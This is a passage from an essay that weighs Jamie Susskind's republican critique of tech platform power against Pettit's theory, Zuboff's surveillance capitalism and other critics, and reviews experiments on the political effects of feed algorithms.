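The parsimony principle addresses an old republican worry that a state strong enough to protect people can also dominate them. Susskind told Bristol Ideas that the last thing he wanted was to move unaccountable power from corporations to governments. But Pettit's main answer to this worry is to give citizens control over the state, regardless of how much the state does. The principle's limit on the amount of state power owes as much to classical liberalism as to republicanism.

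### Accountable power and controlled power

Users control a platform only if someone acting on their behalf can change the result of its decisions. For example, a tribunal could restore a removed post, or a legislature could rewrite the rule. A law that made the platform give reasons whenever it removed a post, publish its figures and answer questions in parliament would make it accountable in the ordinary sense, but users would not control it if it could listen to every complaint and carry on as before.

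Susskind sometimes means this stronger thing. He told Democracy Paradox that people are unfree under the power of others whose actions they cannot understand, "still less control". Varghese likewise reads *Future Politics* as judging liberty by how far people can govern the technologies that govern them. Several of the remedies Susskind proposed in 2022, such as tribunals and licensing, would let an outside body overrule a company, which transparency alone would not do. Even a strong regulator meets Pettit's standard only if the public controls it, so Susskind's argument needs a more precise word than "unaccountable".

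### Can an algorithm dominate anyone?

Republican theorists have written more about digital technology since Susskind's book. Maas (2025), another Dutch thesis, is titled *Freedom in the Digital Age: Designing for Non-Domination*. In his 2026 draft, Pettit includes the relationship between corporations and consumers among those where domination can arise, and calls for welfare laws to help people whose skills a new technology has made redundant.

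Hamilton deals most directly with AI. One of his cases is Victor Miller, who used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor. OpenAI cut off his access, which ended the campaign. Hamilton concedes that the decision may have been reasonable, but a private company had still removed a potential candidate from an election.

At times Hamilton writes as if algorithms themselves dominate people. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram had argued in 2022 that they cannot, because they have no will of their own. They thought automated government might even reduce domination by leaving less to officials' discretion. But they worried that an algorithm for granting loans would simply transmit its creators' will, and wanted customers to be able to challenge it. Their view fits Pettit's definition better, since a dominating agent has to be aware of its power, and in Hamilton's cases that agent is the company.

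The argument about discretion weakens Susskind's complaint that a self-driving car makes no exceptions. When a police officer lets a speeding driver off, the driver depends on the officer's goodwill, somewhat as Nora depends on Torvald's. A car that applies one limit to everybody removes that dependence. A republican should therefore worry less about the car's strictness than about the manufacturer's power to rewrite its rules. Susskind's complaint may still be right, but Pettit's theory does not establish it.

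### Simpson's argument that republican freedom is impossible

Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that Pettit's ideal contradicts itself. Citizens are safe from their government only if they have the power to resist it, but a people with that much power could also dominate any individual citizen. Kolodny has since argued similarly that anyone would be helpless if everybody else joined forces against them.

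Frank Lovett and Pettit answered Simpson in 2019, and Pettit's 2026 draft develops the reply. The reply is that a hostile group that might form one day has no power over anyone until it forms, because domination requires an agent who can interfere now and knows it. Pettit imagines someone walking into a café full of hostile racists. The customers already dominate that person if each knows that the others would back him in taunting the newcomer, but not if each keeps his hatred to himself and has no idea that the others share it.

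The reply preserves the definition, but it makes the newcomer's freedom depend on what the customers know about one another, which one loud remark could change. Kolodny says that this kind of shared power is likely to become known. Pettit agrees, and says this makes domination likely rather than actual. That distinction may be little comfort to a minority, especially now that social media helps hostile people find each other.

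None of this weakens Susskind's complaint about platforms, because they have actual owners who know what power they hold. It matters more for his remedies, which depend on a public strong enough to control both the companies and the state.

### Users who can leave

Many people would say that nobody dominates a user who can delete the app. Republicans have to take this objection seriously, because Pettit counts the right to divorce as a protection against domination. Nora would be much freer if she could leave Torvald and support herself.

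Hamilton replies that leaving is often too difficult. Google collects data through email and document storage, and avoiding Google would mean disconnecting from the internet almost entirely, even at work. Hoeksema is more cautious, and accepts that X's users are not at the mercy of its owner. He borrows a contrast from the philosopher Christopher McCammon, in which a shop assistant who refuses to sell someone sweets has no hold over them, but a dealer who refuses an addict does, because going without seems so hard. Platforms vary between these extremes. Someone who believes that their career depends on LinkedIn, for example, may feel unable to leave it.

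Hoeksema also uses the idea of "micro-domination", meaning many small unchecked powers that add up. The original example was disabled people who depend on carers for one minor choice after another. A slightly skewed news feed is rarely worth deleting an account over, so its effects can accumulate for years. The comparison is strained, because few people depend on X as a disabled person may depend on a carer.

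Hamilton's other reply is better. Leaving a platform protects a person from being banned, but the platform can still influence how other people vote, and that person lives under the politicians those voters elect.

### Race, class and the state

Khoo says that non-domination appeals to theorists who have imagined oppression without experiencing it, and that poor and racialised people do not invoke it in their own struggles, but the history is more mixed. Hamilton names Mary Wollstonecraft and Mary Astell among the early feminists who used such arguments against the power of men. Hoeksema describes American "labour republicans" who used them against employers in the nineteenth century. Khoo is more convincing when she says that elites have often used republicanism as a façade, and that Adam Ferguson's version helped imperial powers make sense of ruling their colonies.

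Her criticism also partly applies to Susskind's use of the theory. He does discuss race, noting for example that a face recognition system trained only on white faces will struggle with others, but his argument mostly sets technology companies against everyone else. E-International Relations similarly criticizes *Future Politics* for addressing a general "you" rather than particular classes and groups. Pettit's theory could have helped here, because he says that poverty, racism and sexism expose some people to far more domination than others, and he wants the state to guarantee them a basic level of resources, education and legal help. Susskind's main remedies regulate companies instead.

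Khoo also finds Susskind "oddly ambivalent" about the state. Any republican would be ambivalent, since the state can both prevent domination and dominate people itself. But her complaint is partly justified, because the parsimony principle gives no standard for judging how much state power is too much.

### Domination without a master

The writers Hoeksema calls radical republicans think Pettit pays too much attention to individual masters. Alex Gourevitch points out that a nineteenth-century worker could leave a particular employer but still had to work for some employer, because employers controlled the productive assets. Dorothea Gädeke compares slavery with mugging. A mugger has power for a few minutes, but a slave who escapes one master is still not safe, because law and custom support slavery itself. She concludes that domination depends on the social structure.

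Pettit agrees that racist norms and unequal bargaining power make domination more likely, but maintains that only agents dominate. If every impersonal constraint counted as domination, he says, people would have to resist unplanned changes in their own language. Hoeksema leaves this dispute open because he thinks reform has to address the structures in either case. For platforms, those structures include business models that depend on personal data, and society's reliance on infrastructure that a few companies own.

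Suppose a court split Facebook into ten companies, all with the same advertising business. None of their owners would have Zuckerberg's present power, but every network might still track its users. Susskind comes closer to the radical view when he objects to "the idea of" a Musk, because he is condemning a position rather than the person who holds it. His licences and professional duties could bind all ten companies, but they would change the tracking only if lawmakers also regulated how the companies make their money.

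## How Susskind's diagnosis differs from Zuboff's and other critics'

Shoshana Zuboff, an emerita professor at Harvard Business School, starts with how technology companies make money. She thinks Google invented a new form of capitalism, much as Ford and General Motors did in the last century. Susskind's complaint would apply even to a powerful company that made no money.

### From search logs to steering

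Zuboff dates surveillance capitalism to about 2001, when the dotcom crash had made Google's investors impatient. Google's leaders had disliked advertising, but under pressure they began using the logs they already kept of how people used the search engine to predict which advertisements each person would click. Zuboff told Naughton (2019), in *'The goal is to automate us'*, that Google's revenue rose by 3,590 per cent between 2001 and its stock market flotation in 2004.

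Zuboff sets out the general process in Nesta's *Professor Shoshana Zuboff on Surveillance Capitalism Q&A*. A company records what people do and uses part of the record to improve its service. The rest is behavioural surplus, which includes things nobody meant to disclose, such as a shopper's hesitation over a row of sweaters. Software turns the surplus into predictions of what people will do next. Users supply the raw material, and the company's real customers are the advertisers, insurers, retailers and other businesses that buy the predictions.

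In Zuboff's account, competition led companies from predicting behaviour to steering it. Companies that sell predictions need accurate ones, so they gathered more data, and then more kinds of data, from phones, homes and cars. Eventually they found that the surest way to predict behaviour is to cause it. Her example is Pokémon Go, a game developed inside Google, which led players to restaurants and shops that had paid for the visits. These businesses had no reason to care whether the company had predicted a visit or caused it.

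The great strength of Zuboff's theory is that it explains why a search company would want to know about people's breakfast conversations without assuming that anyone at the company is wicked. It also explains why she expects little from asking such companies to respect privacy, which she compares to asking a giraffe to shorten its neck.

Zuboff (2022), in *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy*, extended the argument to government. She argues that companies that control what a society can know gradually take over the work of public institutions, which weakens those institutions. She concludes that a country cannot keep both surveillance capitalism and democracy. This claim is hard to test because the two have coexisted for over twenty years and she sets no date by which one must give way.

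In December 2025 Zuboff told El País that AI is "surveillance capitalism continuing to evolve and expand" (Nagovitch, *Shoshana Zuboff, philosopher*, 2025). The description fits how AI companies gathered human writing and pictures to train their models, but it fits their sales less well, since a customer who pays for a chatbot is buying its answers rather than predictions about somebody else.

### Market individualism and the missing law

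Susskind explains the same two decades by a set of ideas, market individualism. He told Bristol Ideas that it is already the industry's governing philosophy, though people seldom spell it out. It leaves the state little to do beyond securing property and contracts. Consent boxes come from this outlook, because they make individuals responsible for their own protection. So does the idea of social media as a market where opinions compete for attention, in which a popular falsehood can beat an unpopular truth.

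Zuboff's account of why governments allowed surveillance capitalism is close to Susskind's, and both writers describe a failure of law. She blames a neoliberal ideology that treats regulation as an attack on freedom, and American security agencies that, after the attacks of September 2001, wanted information more than privacy laws. She writes that surveillance capitalism "is what happened when US democracy stood down".

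Susskind thinks the law failed by leaving powerful people without duties to those under their power, while Zuboff thinks it failed by allowing a particular business model, which then produced the harm. She suggests deleting the word "technology" from our vocabulary to see how quickly the aims of capital appear, whereas Susskind's account of power begins with code. Reviewers have compared the two, and one wrote in 2026 that Susskind is more attentive to politics than to economics.

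Zuboff also has an argument against market individualism that Susskind could use. The economist Friedrich Hayek defended free markets by arguing that nobody can know enough to direct them. Zuboff replies in *Caveat Usor* that companies which track whole populations have ended the ignorance that justified their freedom, and now "know too much to qualify for freedom". This goes too far as a reply to Hayek, since a company can predict clicks well without knowing how to run an economy. But it answers executives who say their markets are too complex for anyone to oversee.

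### Paying people for their data

Susskind told Bristol Ideas that the problem with data is political, not economic. He was answering people who want companies to pay users for their data, so the remark is not a rejection of Zuboff, though it can sound like one out of context. He thinks one person's data is worth little, and that users get Google and Facebook free in exchange. A small payment to each user would not reduce the damage to privacy, liberty and democracy.

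Zuboff also opposes paying people for their data, and more fiercely. She compares negotiating over data ownership to negotiating how many hours a seven-year-old may work in a factory. Ownership would not cover the predictions companies derive from the data. She also expects poor people would end up selling their data as some people sell their organs. Google's contractors have already induced homeless people of colour to sell images of their faces for five dollars.

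Susskind and Zuboff disagree about whether users get a good deal. Susskind called the present arrangement "kind of beneficial for everyone" in economic terms. Zuboff calls it a market failure that survives because people have no comparable alternatives and do not know what companies do with their data. She cites a 2015 survey in which 91 per cent of respondents said a discount was not a fair trade for collecting information without their knowledge, and 55 per cent said the same of better services.

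People give up nothing by answering this way, and many of them presumably went on using Google. Zuboff still has the stronger argument, partly because Susskind himself says, when discussing consent, that hardly anyone understands the terms they accept. If so, their acceptance is poor evidence that the bargain has been good for them.

### Morozov, Doctorow and Noble

The technology critic Evgeny Morozov attacked Zuboff's book in "Capitalism's New Clothes", a 2019 essay in The Baffler. He thinks the problem is capitalism itself, and that Zuboff mistakes its ordinary workings for a mutation. Companies have always looked for advantages over their rivals, and if a law stopped them from using behavioural surplus, they would look for another advantage. Zuboff is open to this objection because she told Naughton that earlier capitalists had "organic reciprocities" with the public, whom they needed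 as workers and customers. This view is generous to early factories, since by her own account it took a great deal of law to civilise them. Susskind is open to the objection too, because most of his remedies leave the companies privately owned and seeking profit.

In *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), the novelist and digital rights campaigner Cory Doctorow accused Zuboff of believing the industry's sales talk. He doubts that companies can control minds. A dominant search engine can mislead people without any psychological insight, by giving them a bad answer when they look nowhere else. Doctorow therefore blames monopoly. He wants to break up the tech giants and make their systems interoperable, so that people could leave a network and still reach their friends on it. According to Larkin's *Digital life doesn't have to be this way* (2026), Doctorow takes a similar line on AI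 and wants people to be angry about monopoly but not blindly terrified of the technology.

In *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), Safiya Noble, who studies information and race, describes Google searches for "black girls" that put pornography among the top results. She argues that commercial search engines reproduce racism and sexism because advertising and popular demand influence the rankings, while the public trusts the results as it would trust a library. Susskind could classify this as perception-control, and he gives similar examples. But Noble starts with the people these rankings harm, while Susskind and Zuboff more often write about citizens or users in general.

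### A subscription service and a state

Zuboff's theory would supply no objection to a large social network that charged five pounds a month, carried no advertising, and collected and kept only the data it needed to run. The limit on data matters because a paid network could otherwise sell its records to an insurer, and Zuboff told Naughton that surveillance capitalism is no more limited to advertising than mass production was to the Model T. Even with that limit, Susskind would ask who could overrule the owner when he closes an account or rewrites the rules on political speech.

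A similar case arose in 2020, when Apple and Google built a system that let phones warn people who had been near someone with Covid-19. The system kept records of contacts on the phones, and the companies would not let health authorities use it to gather those records centrally. Britain abandoned its plan for a central system. Zuboff's 2022 paper treats the episode as two companies subjugating elected governments. She may be right, but the design gave Apple and Google little behavioural surplus, if any. Her complaint here, like Susskind's, is about unaccountable power. She could reply that surveillance profits had bought the companies their position. That reply works for Google, but Apple had earned most of its money by selling phones.

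Zuboff's definition is also harder to apply than it looks. Suppose a film service studies what its subscribers watch late at night so it can keep them watching. This might count as improving the service. The data would then not be surplus, even though the company is using it to steer people for profit.

A government might use the same tracking and scoring tools to decide which benefit claimants to investigate. Susskind's argument applies to this case without any change. Zuboff warns that states may combine with the industry into a surveillance state, and officials could hold what she calls "instrumentarian power", the ability to know and shape behaviour for other people's ends, as easily as executives. But her explanation of why the collecting never stops depends on competition for profit, so she would need a different one for a government that sells no predictions and has no competitors.

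Political campaigns are another case without a profit motive. Lucas, in *The Surveillance Business*, notes that Barack Obama's campaigns pioneered the targeting of voters with detailed data. The establishment became seriously concerned about technology companies only in 2016, after data scientists had used the same skills for Donald Trump and for Vote Leave, the official campaign for Brexit. Many people evidently minded the tools less when they trusted whoever was using them. Susskind warns against this mistake when he says that a better owner would not solve Twitter's problem.

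These cases favour Susskind, but a different one favours Zuboff. A company might record everyone's movements and moods and sell predictions based on them, under a regulator that the public fully controls. Nobody would be dominated in Pettit's sense, so this arrangement would satisfy Susskind's main principle. Zuboff would still say that the company is taking something it has no right to, just as good inspections would not make child labour acceptable. Unchecked power and the taking of private experience look like separate wrongs, which the largest platforms happen to combine.

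### Whether feeds change minds

Zuboff's claim about steering depends partly on whether platforms can change what people do. Field experiments on news feeds are among the best evidence, though most of them measure political attitudes rather than purchases.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, studied American users of X in the summer of 2023. X let users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and a feed of posts that an algorithm selected and ordered. The researchers randomly assigned users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it, and 4,965 people completed the study.

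About 1,200 of them had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Among these, 25 per cent of those who moved to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who kept the chronological feed. Those who moved were also more likely to be hostile to the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, by 41 per cent to 33. Neither party loyalty nor dislike of the other party changed significantly. Moving people off the algorithm had no significant effect on any of these views. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led new users to follow conservative activists, whose posts they would keep seeing in a chronological feed. The people who had chosen a chronological feed may also have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure.

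This helps to explain an earlier result that sceptics could cite against Zuboff. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the sites, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. Switching an algorithm off later may not show what it did when it was new. The switch was also incomplete. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) notes that a chronological feed still contains posts that other people found through the algorithm and reshared.

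In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested alternatives to the platforms' own algorithms. They recruited 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit or X and used a browser extension to change feeds for up to six months around the 2024 election. A control group kept the normal ranking, while the others got one of five alternatives. One favoured political posts that both Republicans and Democrats would probably value, and another added reliable news. Across all five, the gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The effect is small, but the researchers estimate that the gap has grown by only 0.6 points a year in the US over the long run.

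Feeds can therefore change political opinion, at least a little. That makes Zuboff's account of steering more plausible without confirming it. She claims that companies shape behaviour towards results their customers pay for, and the X experiment does not show that anybody paid for views on Zelensky, or that X intended to change them. An experiment on advertising would test her claim more directly, by measuring how much more often people do what a business wants when the platform uses surplus data to target them.

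Susskind's argument depends much less on this research. A company that can ban a politician or read private messages has power over people whatever its feed does to their opinions. If every feed experiment had found no effect, he would have to give up much of what he says about perception-control, but he could keep his points about force and scrutiny. Gauthier and colleagues list as a limitation of their study that a platform can change its algorithm at any time without researchers knowing. Susskind would see that as a main part of the problem.

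### Regulation or abolition

In her 2022 paper, Zuboff argues that regulation cannot achieve its aims when the regulated activity is itself catastrophic for democracy. She wants laws against taking the data in the first place and against markets in predictions, so that companies have neither the data nor a reason to collect it. She thinks attempts to deal separately with disinformation or polarisation will fail as long as this business continues.

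The experiment by Stray and colleagues is modest evidence against that last claim, because it reduced polarisation slightly by changing only the ranking, with the advertising business still in place. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell by well under a minute a day, while time on X rose by about a third of a minute, so a platform might adopt such a ranking without ruining its business. But it would still collect everyone's data, and Zuboff's objection to that would remain however much the feed improved.

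In practice Zuboff is less absolute. She told Naughton that the GDPR was a good start. According to The Irish Times' *'Privacy has been extinguished. It is now a zombie'* (2023), she wanted the EU's Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act, and Britain's online safety bill, to be stepping stones. Susskind could support the same laws, though he would be readier to treat such rules as the goal.

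Abolition would also require a capable regulator, which is difficult to build. Officials would have to decide which data a service needs, and companies would argue that they need nearly all of it. But a ban on collecting data has one advantage over Susskind's approach, because inspectors can usually establish what a company has recorded more easily than they can judge whether a secret algorithm treats millions of people fairly.

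### What Susskind's approach leaves unexplained

Susskind can cover a locked car, a biased recruitment program and a government database with one argument because he says little about what their owners want. This also makes it harder for him to explain why companies behave as they do. Market individualism explains why lawmakers have failed to intervene, but not why companies collect so much data, since a company that faces no rules could just as well collect very little.

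In 2009 the public learned that Google kept people's search histories indefinitely. Its chief executive, Eric Schmidt, said that search engines "do retain this information for some time", as if this were just how they worked. Zuboff replies that the business model, not the search engine, requires the records. Susskind could say that the records give Google power over its users and that Google should answer for it. Both points are correct, but a regulator who knew only Susskind's might limit how long Google can keep searches and consider the problem solved. A regulator who also knew Zuboff's would expect Google to seek equally valuable predictions from another source, such as the location of people's phones.
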